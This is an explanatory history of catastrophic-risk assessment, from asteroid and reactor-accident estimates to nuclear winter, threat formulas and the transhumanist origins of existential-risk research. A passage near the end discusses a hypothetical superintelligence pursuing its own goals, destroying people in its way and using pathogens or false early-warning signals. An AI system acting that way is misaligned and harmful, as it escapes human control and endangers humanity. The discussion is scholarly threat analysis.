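# The "threat environment" and the turn to futurism in risk research, from the late 1990s

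## How catastrophes were assessed before the late 1990s

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a small group of philosophers, engineers and futurists began to list and rank catastrophes that new technologies might cause. They wrote about engineered pathogens, machines that would build objects molecule by molecule, and artificial superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Some of these technologies were at an early stage and others did not yet exist. Such lists describe a "threat environment" (mostly a later label), meaning all the dangers an actor faces over a period, including those it expects to appear.

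Dangers of this sort are hard to rank because much more can be known about some than about others. Astronomers can measure how often large asteroids hit the Earth because the Moon's surface preserves billions of years of impacts. Asteroid impact is therefore a known hazard, meaning one whose frequency or effects can be estimated from a record of past events or a tested physical model. A hostile superintelligence that destroys the society that built it is an emerging risk, a possible harm from a technology so new, or so far from existing, that there are no past cases from which to measure how often the harm occurs.

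The people who drew up the lists borrowed most of their methods. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) trace those methods to scientists of the previous half-century who had worked out how a single cause, such as a nuclear war, might lead step by step to a global disaster. By the mid-1990s an assessor could count past events, work out the probability of a rare accident from the failures of ordinary parts, or use physics to calculate the effects of an unprecedented event.

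### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is a source of harm, such as an asteroid, a river in flood or the core of a nuclear reactor. The harm it does depends on exposure (who or what lies in its path) and vulnerability (how easily they come to harm). In 1908 a body perhaps 60 metres across exploded above Tunguska, in Siberia, with the energy of a very large hydrogen bomb, and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest. Almost nobody lived there, so exposure was very low. The same explosion over a city would have flattened buildings up to about 20 kilometres away. *The Impact Hazard* (1993), by the planetary scientists Morrison and Chapman and the risk psychologist Slovic, illustrates vulnerability by comparing severe floods that struck the United States and India in the same summer. Thousands of people died in India but only a handful in the United States.

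A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, which an assessor uses as a first estimate of its probability. Risk combines that probability with the consequences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) introduces risk with the example of driving. An American then had about a 1 in 130 chance per year of being injured in a car accident, and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being killed in one. If the consequences are measured in a single unit, such as deaths, an assessor can multiply them by the probability to get an expected loss.

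In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Quantitative assessments in earlier decades seldom considered outcomes on that scale. They usually estimated how many deaths to expect in a year.

### Counting impacts

In the early 1990s the US Congress asked NASA how astronomers could find dangerous asteroids and comets more quickly. *The Spaceguard Survey* (Morrison, 1992) reported that an international workshop recommended a systematic search with ground-based telescopes. The case for the search rested on a risk calculation in the report's second chapter, *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*. The calculation is a clear example of the kind of risk assessment that a base rate makes possible.

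The workshop first had to estimate how often impacts occur. Little erases craters on the lunar maria, the dark plains of the Moon, so the density of craters there gives the average rate at which bodies of each size have arrived over the past 3 billion years. Astronomers could check this rate against the asteroids they had found in orbits that cross the Earth's. They had catalogued only 163 of these by the end of 1992, and Morrison and colleagues estimated that the census was less than 10% complete for objects a kilometre across. Even so, the rates based on telescope observations and craters agreed well for bodies larger than about 100 metres. The resulting curve puts the frequency of an explosion like Tunguska's at about once every 300 years, and that of an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe at about once every 500,000 years.

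The workshop then considered the consequences of an impact, which it counted as globally catastrophic if, for instance, it would kill more than a quarter of the world's population. Most of the deaths would come from hunger, because dust in the stratosphere would dim the sunlight and destroy most of a year's crops. Brian Toon, an atmospheric scientist at NASA, estimated that this would take about ten billion tonnes of very fine dust, which a body between 1 and 1.5 kilometres across could raise. The workshop preferred a threshold near 2 kilometres but acknowledged that the true one might lie anywhere between 0.5 and 5 kilometres.

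The rest is multiplication. A person's annual chance of dying in such an impact is 1/500,000 × 1/4, or one in two million. With a world population of about 5.5 billion,

5,500,000,000 × 1/500,000 × 1/4 = 2,750 expected deaths a year.

(The workshop's figure of 2,500 corresponds to a world population rounded to five billion.) A Tunguska-sized impact devastates only about one 100,000th of the Earth's surface. If one occurs every 300 years, a person's annual chance of dying in one is about one in 30 million, fifteen times smaller than the chance of dying in a large impact. The rare, large impacts therefore account for most of the risk.

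Chapman and Morrison took this argument to a wider scientific audience in *Nature* in 1994, and Ball's *Beware bolts from the blue* presented it to newspaper readers in the *Independent*. Chapman and Morrison estimated that a person was about as likely to die from an impact as in an aeroplane crash, and more likely to die from one than from fireworks accidents or terrorist bombs. The comparison depends on two uncertain estimates, the frequency of catastrophic impacts and the threshold energy at which an impact becomes catastrophic. The workshop thought such impacts might be up to twice as frequent as it estimated, or ten times rarer. The threshold was more uncertain. Morrison and colleagues allowed it an error of a factor of ten in either direction, which alone moves a person's lifetime chance of death by impact from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. So even for impacts, the best-recorded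 of all global hazards, the record established the frequency far better than the effects. Nobody had ever seen a modern society lose a harvest everywhere at once, and the workshop noted that there was little research on the economic and social effects.

An average of 2,750 asteroid deaths a year is also an odd measure, because almost every year brings none and one year in half a million brings more than a billion. In *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* the workshop stressed that the figure is artificial and strictly applies only to a world whose population and other causes of death never change. The measure is odder still for larger impacts. Morrison and colleagues counted an impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs as only 50 deaths a year, because it might kill all five billion people alive when they wrote but comes about once in 100 million years. This ranks the possible extinction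 of humanity far below the loss of a quarter of it. Anyone who thinks that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths it involves, because it also prevents all later generations from existing, will reject the ranking, and much of the later literature on existential risk starts from that rejection.

The main benefit of a track record is that it allows estimates to be corrected. NASA expected the Spaceguard search to cut the time needed for a nearly complete census of large Earth-crossing asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. Congress later directed the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across by 2008, and *Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010) reported that it was close to doing so by 2009. During the search, Yale announced that David Rabinowitz and his fellow researchers had halved the estimated number of large near-Earth asteroids,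 to between 500 and 1,000. They gave each a 0.5% chance of hitting the Earth in the next million years, which implies one impact every 200,000 to 400,000 years. Once astronomers have computed an asteroid's orbit, they can usually say whether it will hit within the next few centuries, so the base rate matters only for the objects they have yet to find.

### Building up a probability from parts

Nuclear engineers could not work this way, because the accident that concerned them had not yet happened, and a short record without one rules out very little. In March 1972, as Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom the commission had recruited to estimate the chance and consequences of a major reactor accident. American commercial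 reactors of the relevant type would soon have run for some 200 reactor-years, and none had suffered a melted core. That record fits a true rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but it fits a rate of one in 1,000 almost as well, since at that rate 200 reactor-years would still pass without a melt about four times in five.

Rasmussen got round this by breaking the accident down into failures common enough to have their own records. His team of about 60 people worked for three years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over from the Atomic Energy Commission, published the result in October 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400, after its report number.

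The method uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a large cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and, if the core melts, the containment building fails early one time in 10.

| What happens after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per reactor per year |
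|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling works | 1/1,000 × 99/100 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment holds for a time | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 9/10 | about 1 in 110,000 |
| Cooling fails, containment fails early | 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the branches. It starts from an unwanted result, here the failure of the emergency cooling, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that would produce it. Suppose the cooling fails if two pumps both fail or if a single valve sticks. Each pump fails one time in 20, and the valve sticks three times in 400. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together one time in 400, and adding the valve gives 4/400, the one in 100 used in the example. An engineer can thus use the records of pumps, valves, operators and maintenance crews to estimate the reliability of a whole system that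 has never failed.

This result depends on the pumps failing independently. Suppose the same careless mechanic services both pumps, so that when one fails, the other also fails one time in five. Both then fail together one time in 100 instead of one in 400, and the chance that the cooling fails nearly doubles, to 1.75%. Rasmussen's team knew this problem well and devoted an appendix to it, calling such failures common mode failures. They also knew that earlier uses of reliability methods had generally produced failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience.

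The team traced thousands of accident paths and ran 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population through a computer. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or one chance in 200 per year for the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980. They calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 people or more, the same as their figure for a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American population centre.

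Critics objected more to the confidence with which these results were presented than to the trees. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's short history of the affair, concedes that limited data made the calculations uncertain and that the executive summary hid this uncertainty by presenting the very low probabilities with confidence. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), an independent evaluation by the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged the commission's position. The same year the commission appointed an outside review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the methodology but severely criticized how the study had presented its results. In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. With between 50 and 100 reactors running, the study's own figure implied only a one or two per cent chance of a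 core melt between the study's publication and that accident. A single accident cannot refute such an estimate, but it is a good reason to suspect that the true rate was higher.

A deeper limit is that a tree contains only the accident sequences its makers have thought of. Rasmussen's team admitted that they could not prove they had included every important sequence, but argued that their systematic search made a serious omission unlikely. The method remained in use after the dispute, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such probabilities with engineering judgement throughout its regulation. But the method needs records of how parts have performed. When Brookhaven National Laboratory carried out an earlier study in 1957, reactors were themselves an emerging technology, and the United States had a few small military power plants and no commercial ones. According to the Nuclear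 Regulatory Commission, the engineering information needed to estimate the probability of accidents in future plants did not exist, so the analysts concentrated on an upper limit for the damage and gave little attention to its likelihood. Anyone writing in the 1990s about machines that had not yet been built faced much the same problem.

### Calculating what has never happened

A third approach does without any record of the event and relies on physics. Scientists at work on the first nuclear tests used it when they asked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the Earth's atmosphere. They could hardly consult past cases, so they calculated, and they soon dismissed the fear. (Physicists later gave similar reassurances about particle colliders.)

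The most famous calculation of this kind concerned the climate after a nuclear war. By the early 1980s some scientists believed that smoke might be a greater danger than radioactivity, and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named its effect on the climate "nuclear winter". In 1983 Turco, the astronomer Carl Sagan and three colleagues, including Toon, published a study of it in *Science*. The reasoning starts from an assumed war, with a given number and size of warheads and a given set of targets. From the targets one estimates how much would burn and how much soot would rise, and from the height of the soot how long it would stay up. The soot determines how much sunlight reaches the ground, which determines the temperature and, in turn, the harvest. The last step is to estimate how many people would starve.

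Each link has a physical basis, but errors multiply from one link to the next. If five quantities along the chain are each off by a factor of two in the same direction, the answer is off by a factor of 32. Some of the early inputs were also crude. The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds to spread the smoke unevenly or oceans to release stored heat. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported in *Foreign Affairs* that three-dimensional models, which include both, gave considerably milder cooling, and they judged the most apocalyptic conclusions very improbable.

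Sagan had intensified the dispute by going to the public first. Before the paper in *Science* came out, he had written a cover story for the magazine *Parade*. According to Beard and Torres, he told readers that a nuclear war would destroy global civilisation and that there was a real possibility of human extinction. The milder models were strong evidence against extinction but much weaker evidence against famine, because crops fail long before the ground freezes. Morrison and colleagues, writing after the main exchanges, argued that a drop of a few degrees over many months was enough to cause large-scale starvation, since few nations store a year's supply of food. The dispute did not show how likely a nuclear war was, but it narrowed the range of plausible outcomes because the two sides disagreed about things that a better model could settle, such as the heat capacity of the oceans.

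There was no useful base rate for nuclear war, and there still isn't. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, when no other country had any, and no two nuclear powers have ever exchanged nuclear strikes. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, cite a 2013 estimate, based on indirect evidence, that put the probability of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, but they add that the true chances may never be known. Nuclear war was still less speculative than superintelligence was in the 1990s, because the weapons existed, governments had tested them, and engineers had measured the blast well enough for asteroid researchers to use the results. Morrison and colleagues estimated the area that an impact would devastate with a rule from a standard handbook on nuclear weapons, calibrated against Tunguska, in which the area grows as the two-thirds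 power of the energy. Toon's estimate of how much dust an impact would have to produce to be catastrophic started from the nuclear winter calculations.

The word "known" therefore covers different kinds of knowledge. Astronomers knew fairly well how often large impacts occur but had to model their effects. Physicists knew the immediate effects of a nuclear war fairly well but had to guess at its frequency. Engineers knew how often a reactor's components failed and used this to infer the likelihood of an accident. Anyone assessing the risk from a hostile superintelligence had no frequency data, no components with failure records and no measured effects on which to base a model.

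### The scientists who had already raised the alarm

Nuclear weapons also led scientists to organise for the first time to warn of global catastrophe. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945. In 1947 they put the Doomsday Clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight, with midnight standing for global destruction. According to Beard and Bronson, the editor moved it to three minutes in 1949, after the first Soviet test, and it reached two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bombs, then was set back to seventeen in 1991. Well-informed people chose the settings by judgement, without deriving them from a frequency or a model. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists issued a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs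 might end the human race. The Pugwash Conferences, which grew out of the manifesto, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957.

Warnings like these are difficult to score afterwards because people act on them. In the early 1960s President Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them. One can read this as a failed forecast or, as Beard and Bronson do, as evidence that policy worked, helped by treaties for which the Pugwash scientists had done some of the groundwork. We cannot tell which reading is right from the number of nuclear states alone.

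In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international circle of scientists, economists, diplomats and officials, issued a different sort of warning in a report called *The Limits to Growth*. The researchers used measured trends and a computer model to simulate how population, industry, pollution, food production and resource use affected one another, rather than studying a single weapon or accident. They concluded that if the trends in all five continued unchanged, the world would reach the limits to growth within the next hundred years. Because the conclusion was conditional, a critic could refute it only by finding fault with the model or by waiting to see what happened if the trends continued unchanged for a century.

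## What "threat environment" means

An actor's threat environment is all the dangers it faces, considered together. The phrase comes from military and intelligence analysis, where a threat is normally a state or group that might attack. Before the late 1990s, most risk assessors studied one danger at a time, such as an asteroid impact, a reactor meltdown or a nuclear war.

### Capability and intent

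In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer put this idea into a formula:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

Capability is what a rival could do, and intent is how much it wants to do it. Singer multiplied the two because a threat needs both. British submarines could destroy many American cities, but Americans see almost no threat from them because they believe Britain has almost no intent to attack. A group that hates the United States but has no weapons also poses almost no threat. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so the formula is more useful as a rule of reasoning than as a measurement.

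Both quantities are also estimates. An analyst can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but has to infer intent from speeches and behaviour, and a frightened government may infer it from the missiles themselves. Two states that arm only out of fear can therefore come to see each other as more threatening, although neither plans to attack. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how governments misread one another, counted Singer, with some qualification, among the theorists of misperception who had analysed the Cold War.

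Until 1991 the Soviet Union dominated American estimates of both capability and intent. After it dissolved, defence planners had to describe a more scattered set of dangers. In their *National military strategy of the United States, 1997*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the country no longer faced a rival superpower, but that states and other actors could still challenge it, including by indirect means such as terrorism. The White House's *National Security Strategy 1997* called the dangers "unprecedented in their complexity" and listed ethnic conflict, outlaw states, terrorism, drugs, organised crime, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, environmental damage and rapid population growth. Singer's formula does not apply to the last two, because nobody intends them as an attack.

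In February of that year Lieutenant General Patrick Hughes, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described to the Senate the threats the country faced "now and well into the next century". Hughes said his statement, *Global Threats and Challenges to the United States and Its Interests Abroad* (1997), reflected the baseline threat assessment for the Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's review of its strategy and forces. He called his subject the "global security environment", and Secretary of Defense Cohen used the same words as a section title in *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review* (1997). The planners worked from threats to strategy and then to resources, so their view of the threats affected how large a force they thought the country needed.

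In a critique for the libertarian Cato Institute, David Isenberg complained that the review had failed to recognise "a more benign threat environment". He also objected that it kept the requirement to be able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time and never questioned an interventionist foreign policy. These objections are connected, because Hughes's assessment assumed that the United States would remain a global power, and a country with fewer commitments abroad has fewer threats to plan for. A threat environment therefore depends on what the actor wants to protect as well as on what its rivals can do.

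### How the phrase reached risk research

Writers on human extinction used other terms for a similar overview. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, hoped that a clearer understanding of the "threat picture" would help people form better strategies. Torres (2016), in *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, wrote of the "threat situation". The phrase "threat environment" does not seem to appear in the field's own writings of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

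The phrase "threat environment" does appear in a much later blog post, Collapse of Industrial Civilization's *The Naked Apocalypse* (2025), which describes the threat environment as having expanded by the early twenty-first century to include biotechnology, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. The post draws on the work of the philosopher Émile Torres, whose history of extinction thinking, *Human Extinction* (2024), describes a series of "existential moods". But the sentence is the blogger's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence that Torres uses the phrase and no evidence that anyone in the field used it in 2002.

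The move from defence planning to risk research also changes who faces the threats. The Pentagon was planning for a state with possible enemies abroad, while Bostrom was concerned with threats to all of humankind and its successors. Except for hostile aliens, any agent that wanted to destroy humankind would be either human or built by humans.

Bostrom kept Singer's emphasis on estimates. He counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people feared it might ignite the atmosphere. The fear was groundless, but a decision has to rest on the best estimate available at the time. On this view, a threat environment can shrink because of a new calculation, even if the weapons do not change.

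### What it adds to a list of hazards

The related terms are easiest to tell apart with one example, a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A source of harm | The virus |
| Vulnerability | How easily exposed people come to harm | Few people are immune |
| Scenario | One possible course of events | A technician catches the virus and boards a flight |
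| Risk register | An organisation's list of risks, usually with a likelihood, a severity and a responsible person for each | The laboratory's entries for leaks, fires and theft |
| Threat environment | All the dangers an actor faces over a period, including those it expects to appear | For a government, this laboratory, its enemies, natural disasters and techniques that nobody has yet invented |

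One reason to consider dangers together is that small probabilities add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity faces ten independent dangers, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Someone who reads a risk register one entry at a time might dismiss every danger and so underestimate the total risk.

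Dangers also affect one another. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, calls climate change and the loss of biodiversity "context risks", because their most important effect may be to make other dangers worse, for example by making conflict more likely. To see what this does to the numbers, suppose that the chance of a nuclear war in a given decade is 1% in ordinary times and 3% during severe food shortages, and that such shortages have a one in four chance of occurring. The overall chance of war is then

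3/4 × 1% + 1/4 × 3% = 1.5%.

Preventing the shortages would cut the risk of war by a third, but a register that lists war and climate separately would not show this.

A dangerous technology can sometimes protect against other dangers. Bostrom thought that a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb had a good chance of diverting an asteroid if astronomers spotted the asteroid in time. He also suggested that medicine based on molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building objects molecule by molecule, might eventually make biological weapons no longer a worry, though the technology would bring hazards of its own. A proposal to abandon a dangerous technology therefore has to take into account the defences that would be lost.

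The Pentagon's planners accepted that they could not fully predict challenges beyond their normal planning period. Bostrom looked well beyond any such period. In his rough ranking of ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, he put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology, which did not exist, above nuclear war. He also included "something unforeseen", because it would be foolish to assume that anyone had already thought of every significant risk. Rasmussen's team had faced the same difficulty with reactor accidents. Such an entry makes clear that the list may be incomplete, but nobody can trace how an unnamed cause would lead to disaster or work out how to stop it.

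A threat environment also changes as its actors do. Torres argued that dual-use technologies, which can serve both good and harmful ends, were becoming more powerful and in some cases easier to obtain, so that more individuals and groups could do great damage. *Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* applies a similar argument to international security. Frameworks built around states work badly once other groups can obtain powerful technologies, which is one reason analysts have moved from threats towards risks. They can estimate a risk from only a probability and a consequence, without identifying the adversary that a threat in Singer's sense requires.

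### Sorting catastrophes by cause

Beard and Torres call the usual way of studying these dangers the "etiological approach" (etiology is the study of causes). A researcher sorts possible catastrophes by their primary cause, such as an asteroid, an engineered pathogen or a superintelligence. The researcher then traces the links from each cause to the disaster and looks for one that somebody could break. For nuclear winter, governments could break the chain near its start by reducing their arsenals or near its end by storing food.

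According to Beard and Torres, the scientists who first worked this way usually preferred to stop the cause of a disaster. They often opposed measures that would reduce people's exposure or vulnerability, such as civil defence and famine relief. They had good reason to fear that these measures would not work, and also worried about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care to prevent a disaster when one expects protection from it. But someone who doesn't know which disaster will come first has good reason to store food, which helps after an asteroid impact, a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war.

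Beard and Torres argue that the etiological approach works only if a few causal paths lead to the disaster and researchers can model those paths simply enough to design a remedy. These conditions fit an asteroid strike much better than a world in which food shortages lead to wars. The approach is therefore in some tension with the idea of a threat environment, because it separates dangers that the idea is meant to consider together. Bostrom considered many dangers in one paper but gave most of them separate entries and mentioned their interactions only in passing. Later researchers paid more attention to vulnerability and exposure, and *Democratising Risk* criticizes the field's "simplistic, threat-based models of risk assessment".

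### Tools, agents, error and terror

In *Agential Risks*, Torres divided the cause into a tool and an agent. A tool is any technology an agent could use to achieve its ends. An agent is any entity, whatever it is made of, that can choose its own actions. Torres complained that scholars had described dangerous tools in detail but hardly studied who might use them.

A thought experiment supports the complaint. World X has many technologies that could destroy its dominant species, but that species almost never resorts to violence. World Y has only one such technology, but its inhabitants are warlike. Y is clearly more likely to destroy itself, even though X looks far more dangerous judged by its technology alone. The reasoning resembles Singer's, since a tool does nothing without an agent to use it.

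Unlike Singer, Torres allowed for harm that nobody intends. An agent may cause a catastrophe through "error" or "terror", a distinction that Torres credited to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. Error includes accidents and misjudgements, as when a government mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. Terror means intended harm. Torres thought that far more agents might cause an existential catastrophe by accident than on purpose, because few would want one. Anyone who set out to kill every human being would have to be willing to die as well. Torres argued that neither North Korea nor al-Qaeda fits this description, because each wants its own side to survive. Either might still start a war that killed a great many people.

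The few people who might want everyone dead are hard to identify, as Torres's use of one case illustrates. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grievance over zoning, armoured a bulldozer, demolished a series of buildings in his town and then shot himself. In February 2016 Torres used him to show the mindset of people with a death wish for humanity. By August Torres was using him as a model of someone who might wreck civilisation without meaning to kill anyone, since nobody else had died and some sympathetic residents said he had tried not to hurt people. Because the same writer read a well-documented, completed attack in both ways, estimates of what unknown people will want in thirty years deserve little confidence.

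### Four test cases

An asteroid has no intent, so Singer's formula gives a threat of zero, although the chance of a catastrophic impact is not zero. Torres puts such natural dangers in a separate category and applies the distinction between tool and agent mainly to the misuse of technology. "Threat" in "threat environment" therefore has to mean any danger, with or without an enemy. Agents still matter, because people decide whether to search for asteroids and whether to build something that could deflect one.

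When a pathogen escapes from a laboratory by accident, nobody intends harm, so Singer's formula again gives zero. Torres would call the escape an error. Torres worried about amateur biologists working in basements and garages, because more experimenters mean more accidents. If each laboratory had a one in 10,000 chance per year of releasing a dangerous organism, a thousand laboratories would have one release every ten years on average, and a million would have 100 a year, even if nobody's intentions changed. This assumes that amateurs would handle organisms as dangerous as those in professional laboratories, but most would have no reason to.

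Climate change fits neither error nor terror very well. People burn coal and oil on purpose, and many know what this does to the climate, but warming is not their aim. Torres treats warming as an accidental by-product of industrial civilisation. One person's mistake can cause a laboratory leak, but not climate change. A government can try to catch one terrorist or improve one laboratory, but to limit warming, many governments have to change what billions of people do every day.

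A superintelligence is hardest to classify, because the tool is itself the agent. Torres observed that most writers treated it as a dangerous technology. Torres argued that a narrow AI system is a tool, but a system with at least human-level intelligence could make its own decisions to pursue its own goals. Torres therefore listed superintelligence among the agents that might cause a catastrophe on purpose, but thought it more likely to destroy people because they were in the way of some other goal than because it hated them. "Terror" is a poor name for that, and although "error" might describe the programmers' mistake in giving it the wrong goal, the machine's own action would be deliberate.

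Torres added that a superintelligence would also need tools. It might make a pathogen in an automated laboratory, build weapons with nanotechnology or start a nuclear war by feeding false signals to an early-warning system. Each of these disasters has two entries on an ordinary list of causes, one for the superintelligence and one for the weapon. An assessor who estimates the entries separately and adds them up will count the same disaster twice.

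## How futurists came to study danger

Futurism means reasoning about what technologies are possible, when they may arrive and what they would do. In the 1990s much of it came from transhumanists, people who think we should use technology to go beyond our biological limits. They hoped for far longer lives, better minds and, in time, settlements around other stars. By 2001 one of them, Bostrom, had written a catalogue of the ways such technologies might end intelligent life. Many of their dated essays and mailing-list messages survive, so a historian can follow the change in some detail.

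### From enthusiasm to risk

The engineer Eric Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare people for molecular nanotechnology. He expected great wealth and better medicine from it, but also feared machines that might copy themselves out of control. The institute therefore dealt with benefits and dangers together a decade before most transhumanists did.

The Extropians had wider hopes. Max More and Tom Morrow started their journal, *Extropy*, in 1988, and the Extropy Institute grew out of it. The institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* has entries on its email lists and conferences. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a later essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan sums up extropianism as the belief that we should settle space and create or become countless kinds of minds very different from our own. Beard and Torres say the internet helped people with such hopes form a community.

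In the summer of 1996 the Extropians' mailing list discussed a paper by Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology. Hanson argued that because nobody has seen a civilisation spreading through space, something must stop nearly every planet from producing one. He concluded that this obstacle might lie in our past or in our future. On 13 August a list member, in *Re: The great filter* (1996), recommended the paper to every transhumanist. The archived copy lacks the sender's name, but Hanson's reply, *The Great Filter* (1996), sent less than three hours later, attributes the same words to Niklas Bostrom.

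The next month another member suggested that the obstacle might lie ahead, perhaps in ruthless AI systems or self-copying nanomachines. In *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), Hanson answered that for an extropian this was "a truly terrifying prospect". If it was true, he wrote, extropians should become obsessed with finding and avoiding disasters. He referred them to the list in *The End of the World*, a new book by the philosopher John Leslie. Hanson reasoned that people who want to reach the stars should study whatever might stop them, though he had no new evidence about any weapon.

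In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), Bostrom, by then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed that some philosophers should become generalists who predict where technology is going, because specialists left the largest questions to politicians and the popular press. Some of those questions concerned the survival of intelligent life, but much of the essay is about other topics, such as uploading (running a copy of someone's mind on a computer) and whether life could last for ever. In the essay, the dangers come from the same source as the benefits. Bostrom wrote that a nanotechnology that could make all the goods people want could also make "all the evils we don't want". He thought its military use even more threatening than an accident.

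His idea of transhumanism allowed for this concern. A person might believe that only a century-long ban on new technology could prevent a nanotechnological doomsday and still be a transhumanist, provided she had reached that view by weighing consequences and not from a general fear of technology.

The World Transhumanist Association officially took up the concern. Bostrom (1998), in *Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, told the list in February that the new association aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline. It would publish a *Journal of Transhumanism* and raise public awareness of the benefits of future technologies, "but also the risks".

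The members took longer to say what the risks were. That July they began writing a joint list of frequently asked questions, and in *FAQ: General questions* (1998) Bostrom added one about dangers at the suggestion of Michael Nielsen, another participant. Two days later Bostrom (1998) sent round several questions that needed answers and said he was too tired to answer them. Someone had already explained why transhumanists want to live longer ("Because I like living"), but no one had yet answered the question "Might transhuman technologies be dangerous?"

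The finished *Transhumanist FAQ* ran to more than 15,000 words and had at least 50 contributors. In *The FAQ is completed!* (1999), Bostrom observed that many of the questions were really objections. Where an objection pointed to a genuine problem, he wanted transhumanists to take it into account rather than explain it away. In later editions, the question about dangers became whether future technologies could "even cause our extinction". Bostrom answered yes in the 2003 edition and singled out biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence as especially serious dangers.

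Some members wanted to study risk partly to improve transhumanism's image. In August 1999 Anders Sandberg wrote that good studies of the pros and cons would stop people from thinking of transhumanists as naive technophiles. Bostrom objected, in *Re: >H RE: Present dangers to transhumanism* (1999), that the real reason to study the risks was the danger itself. He wrote that anticipating and averting threats ought to be "one half of transhumanism", and that the Foresight Institute had shown how to do this for nanotechnology. He proposed to begin by separating true threats, such as destructive nanotechnology and malicious AI, from the much smaller ones that worried the public, such as genetically modified food and cloning. He gave no evidence for that division in the message, but he did set out a plan to rank the threats and then look for strategies against them.

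Bostrom carried out the first part himself. He presented *Existential Risks* at a Foresight gathering and posted it to the list in May 2001, warning of spoilers for anyone who planned to hear it at a transhumanist conference in Berlin. It came out in 2002 in the association's journal, now called the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk studies from this paper.

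### Reasoning about machines that do not exist

These writers extended trends, asked what physics permits, and drew conclusions from humanity's place in the universe. None of them could count past disasters the way astronomers count craters.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from trends. The cost of computing had fallen exponentially as the technology changed from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. Kurzweil expected it to keep falling after chips reached their limits, and predicted that computers would match the human brain in speed and memory by about 2020. Bostrom was more cautious. He took Moore's law to mean that processor speed doubles every 18 months or so, which gives ten doublings in 15 years and makes computers about 1,000 times faster. He thought extrapolations beyond 15 years were very uncertain,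 because the industry would need a new kind of technology to keep up the pace. Kurzweil answered such doubts by arguing that the industry had already changed its technology several times without a break in the trend.

A small error in the assumed growth rate produces a large error in a long-range forecast. Over 40 years, computer speed would increase about 100 million times if it doubled every 18 months, but only about one million times if it doubled every two years. Even a correct extrapolation predicts only a quantity, such as calculations per second. It doesn't show that anyone will know how to program the machine, much less that the machine will be dangerous. Bostrom reported that a Japanese project under Hugo de Garis aimed to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. Computers did become faster, but the brain had not been built by then.

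Drexler relied on what he called "exploratory engineering" rather than on a trend. An engineer using this method works out the principles of a machine that nobody yet has the tools to build, and checks that the design is consistent with physical law and the limits of its materials. The main example was the assembler, a molecular machine that would place atoms in almost any arrangement that physics allows. He thought that designing machines before they could be built would give people time to anticipate dangers and work out countermeasures.

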